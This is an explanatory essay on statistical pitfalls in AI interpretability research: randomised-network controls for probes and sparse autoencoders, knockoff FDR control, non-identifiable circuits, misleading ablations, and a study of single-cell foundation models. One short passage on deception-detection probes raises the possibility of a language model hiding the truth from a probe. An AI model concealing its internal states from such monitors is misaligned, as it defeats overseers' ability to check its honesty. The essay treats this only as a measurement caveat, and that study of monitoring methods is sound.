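People often cite the salmon as evidence that brain scanning is unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, partly blame the original paper's only figure, which shows the result before correction but not after. The original data are lost, so they scanned another dead salmon and again found clusters before correction and none after.

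### A language model that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and reduced the averages to principal components. Some components correlated with the reviews' sentiment at $p < 0.05$, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

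The researchers expect a correction for multiple tests to remove the correlations. It would not remove the probe's success, which may not be due to chance. A random network still represents "awful" and "wonderful" with different numbers, and the averaged activations keep a trace of which words occurred. The probe can learn from the labels which traces go with bad reviews. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, even though the network did not compute sentiment.

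Beating guessing is therefore too easy a test for the probe. The researchers propose giving the network new random weights many times, training a new probe each time, and counting how often the new probe is at least as accurate as the one on the real network. This count gives a p-value, just as the shuffles do in the HSIC test for dependence.

The test used 100 randomised networks, so the smallest possible p-value was $1/101$, or about 0.0099. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the probes on the randomised networks. Beating chance is therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent it, especially since BERT's advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

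For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed the test. Another experiment used the language model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors that enter the first layer already explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, while the final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones. The control can also support a finding, in this case that training improved the network's representation of geography.

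Testing several layers also needs a correction. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0042. A p-value that low requires at least 239 randomised networks, so 100 are too few. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, 100 are enough if at least three layers beat all of them.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe the text that activates each one. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to recognise the words that activate the feature.

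In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well on automated interpretability as those from the trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest model. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

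The last result may explain why random networks score so well. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on that word, and a description such as "active on the word Tuesday" is then accurate. Features from the randomised networks did mostly respond to one or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to more varied words, but the description score did not reflect this difference.

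In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which either the directions or the patterns that activate them stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
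| Quality of the features' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines was not fully random, despite its name. Training could change each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at least 0.8, so up to 36 per cent ($1 - 0.8^2$) of the direction's squared length could be learned. A fully trained autoencoder should still do clearly better than this baseline if the measures reflect how well an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts.

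Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The recovered directions were almost exclusively the most frequently active ones, so good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the rare ones.

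### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

Enkhbayar addressed the multiple-testing problem by applying knockoffs to an autoencoder on one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of the autoencoder's 32,768, created a knockoff of each, and fitted a penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 features and knockoffs. The knockoff+ rule selected 129 features at a target FDR of 0.1. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the highly active features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

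Picking features by eye offers no control of false findings, so this is an improvement. However, the guarantee is weaker than Enkhbayar claims. The introduction says that the method controls the FDR without assuming normality, but the method draws the copies from a normal distribution. Autoencoder features are far from normal, because most of them are zero most of the time. One of the three highest-scoring features was active on only 5.2 per cent of inputs. Suppose such a feature is 1 on 5 per cent of sentences and 0 on the rest. Draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would be negative 41 per cent of the time, but the real feature is never negative. If the regression can use this mismatch, useless features may score higher than their copies more than half the time, and the true FDR could exceed 0.1.

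Even with perfect copies, 0.1 would limit only the average share of false findings over many repetitions. More than 10 per cent of the 129 findings could therefore be false, although Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report 10 per cent as the maximum. The study used one random seed, and new copies would probably give a somewhat different selection.

Keeping only the most active features does not in itself bias the test, because the choice did not use the labels, but it does change what is being tested. The test measures whether a feature adds information to the other 511, so a selected feature may seem informative only because it is correlated with one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out. The selection also tends to exclude rare features. A feature that responds only to the word "masterpiece" might predict positive reviews very well but have a low average activation. The 25 per cent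 figure therefore can't be extended to the whole autoencoder.

The test also does not show that the 383 unselected features are noise. A duplicate feature can track sentiment closely and still be null, like one of two matching thermometers. A few redundant features also lower the power for all the others, because Enkhbayar's version of knockoffs uses the strongest redundancy among the features to set the gap between every feature and its knockoff copy.

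The study seems to have missed real features. Of the 512 features, 332 scored above their copies and at most 180 below. If the copies are valid, useless features score above and below them about equally often, so only about 180 of the 332 can be useless. This leaves about 152 real features, at least 23 more than the test selected. Useless features get very negative scores by chance, but Enkhbayar calls the features with the most negative scores misleading.

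Two other figures in the study provide no further support. The selected features differ from the rest by a standardised effect size of 1.79, but taking the top quarter of any list creates such a gap. By the same formula, the top quarter of random normal numbers has an effect size of 2.7. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4 per cent was measured on its training data.

The largest gap is that Enkhbayar's regression predicts the labels people gave the sentences, not Pythia's own output, so an autoencoder feature could pass even if the network never uses it. A randomised Pythia would also produce features that pass a perfect knockoff test, because its activations still carry information about the words of the review. Those features would be associated with sentiment, but they would be false positives if treated as findings about the network. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association does not imply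 causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. Running the same procedure on randomised networks would be another useful check.

### Findings that fail on new data

A probe is a fitted model, so it can fail on new data. This matters a great deal for probes meant to detect when a language model is lying. Some have reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out examples of deception, but *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that the researchers behind such probes do not yet consider them robust.

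*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two probes for truth, one refitted for a particular version of the prompt and the other left unchanged. Both were perfect on held-out examples in which the model complied. On the same set of harder trials, the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986.

An AUC of 0.080 means that the probe ranked the examples almost completely backwards. Someone who had only this probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth, but the other probe could still detect it. A likely explanation is that truth and the model's answer coincide whenever the model is honest, so a probe can learn to detect either one and still pass the test. The two differ only when the model gives a false answer. Held-out examples of the same kind cannot show which one the probe has learned to detect, just as patients from the same hospitals could not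 show why asthma seemed to protect against death from pneumonia.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, studies from 2025 found that autoencoder features, like probes, often fail to generalise to other settings or tasks. The same is true of circuits, which are small sets of connected components that supposedly carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find a circuit using one narrow type of prompt, so they should also test it on prompts they have deliberately varied.

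### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error.** The result varies with the sample or the random seed, or the researchers did not correct for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network poorly, like a straight line fitted to a parabola.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
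- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** For example, researchers show that a probe can read sentiment from the activations and report that the network computes it.

The random BERT combines estimation error with a mismatched claim. The researchers regard non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because neither more data nor a correction for multiple tests can solve it. They demonstrate this with a very small network. Its input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

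$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B.$$

A common way to test a circuit is to keep its components, set all the others to 0 and check whether the output stays the same. Keeping only $A$, only $B$ or both reproduces the output for every input. All three circuits have zero error, so there is no chance error for a correction to reduce. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between $A$ and $B$ either, because they are interchangeable.

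A different kind of intervention distinguishes between the circuits. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the output changes to 1, but the circuit that contains only $B$ wrongly predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only $A$ in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. The researchers recommend adding such interventions where possible, and otherwise reporting all the explanations that fit. They concede that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

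### Ablations that create states a network never meets

The intervention that separates the circuits creates a state with $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, which never occurs in normal operation because $A$ and $B$ are always equal. The experiment therefore measures how the network behaves outside its data, the same problem that arises when shuffling one of two matching thermometers.

Suppose a second network outputs 1 only if both components are 1. It gives the same output as the first network for every input. But setting $A$ to 0 has no effect on the first network, while it makes the second one output 0 every time. Ablation would therefore make $A$ seem irrelevant in one network and indispensable in the other. Both results correctly describe the mechanism, but they don't measure how much information $A$ adds on real inputs, which is none in both cases because $B$ already provides it.

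Setting a component to zero is the simplest ablation and can be the most misleading. Suppose a component's output is always between 9 and 11 on real inputs, and a later component adds 3 to the final output for each unit by which that value falls below 5. On real inputs, the later component adds nothing. Setting the first component to zero makes the later one add 15, so the first looks very important, even though replacing its output with its average, 10, would change nothing.

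Averages can be unrealistic too. If $X$ is 0 half the time, the average of $A$ is 0.5, a value it never takes. Copying $A$ from a run on another input gives a value that occurs, but it is often inconsistent with $B$. These choices correspond to replacing an input feature with a constant or shuffling it, and have the same weaknesses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which replacing part of a network's activations gave a convincing but false result by activating a different pathway from the one under study.

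Redundancy produces the opposite error. In the first network, ablating $A$ or $B$ alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both destroys it. Similarly, dropping one of two near-duplicate measurements hardly affects a forecast. Something similar happens in large language models, where other pathways compensate for an ablated component, which researchers call the hydra effect. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. Ablating components in groups helps, but it multiplies the number of tests.

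### Baselines and corrections in a study of cell models

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied many of these checks together to two neural networks, scGPT and Geneformer, trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells. Their attention heads calculate attention weights, which determine how much the network's representation of one gene draws on that of another. Biologists have interpreted these weights as showing which genes regulate which.

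Kendiukhov tested this against experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. The table gives the AUC for predicting which genes changed in a leukaemia cell line and a retinal cell line. The attention weights come from Geneformer's layer 13 for the leukaemia cells and layer 15 for the retinal cells.

| Predictor | Leukaemia cells | Retinal cells |
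|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the second gene's activity | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three simple properties of the second gene | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention weights | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

An AUC of 0.70 is not enough to show regulation, because a gene's variance also predicts well, as the third row shows. That variance does not depend on which gene the biologists turned down, so it can't represent a relation between the two. It probably predicts well because highly variable genes are more likely to show a large change in any experiment. Adding the attention weights to a model that already included each gene's average activity, its variance and how often its activity read as zero did not improve the predictions. For the leukaemia cells, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −0.001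 to 0, which is evidence against an improvement and not just a failure to detect one.

The study also shows how a finding can depend on the setting. Attention and correlation tied in the leukaemia cells, but attention did better in the retinal cells. In an experiment that turned genes up instead of down, attention did worse than correlation, with an AUC of 0.55 against 0.65. A researcher with only the retinal data could have reported that attention captures regulation better than correlation. Simple gene properties, however, beat attention and correlation in both cell types.

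Kendiukhov listed 153 statistical tests and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the 95 whose p-values the study used to test hypotheses. Of these, 63 remained significant. The choice of which tests to include was partly subjective, and including tests with very small p-values makes it easier for the others to pass. One test, on whether gene relations carry over between species, had a p-value below $10^{-300}$. Kendiukhov therefore repeated the correction with all 153 entries and with only one test per analysis. Of 17 headline results, 12 came out the same under all three versions.

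Publishing the list lets readers check the correction. Three tests with p-values of 0.030, 0.031 and 0.032 are listed as not significant. But if 63 of 95 tests pass, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is at least $63/95 \times 0.05 = 0.033$, and all three should have passed, so at least one of the count and the list is wrong. The error doesn't affect the comparison with simple gene properties, where the p-values are below $10^{-12}$.

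The ablation results are less convincing. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched a database of known regulatory relations. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 had no significant effect on the AUC, which stayed between 0.701 and 0.704. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov infers that the regulatory signal is spread redundantly over the network, and supports this by showing that the ablations did change the network's internal states.

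Some of these results may have a simpler cause, which is that the ablated components act after the attention weights being scored. The baseline of 0.704 is the same as the AUC of the attention weights in layer 13. If the ablation experiments also took their weights from that layer, switching off all the heads in layer 14 could not have changed them, because later layers do not affect earlier ones. The AUC stayed exactly at the baseline after that ablation and after ablations of other components in layers 13 to 15 that act after layer 13's attention. An ablation in layer 8 did lower the AUC. The check on internal states would not have caught this problem, since an ablation in layer 14 changes the network's later states and output without affecting the weights in layer 13. A better check would confirm that the ablation can affect the quantity being scored.

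Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study lacks a positive control, meaning a case with known regulatory relations that the method should detect. Without one, a negative result could mean that the test missed relations the network does encode. A negative control such as the dead salmon can't rule this out, because it only tests whether a method finds effects where there are none.
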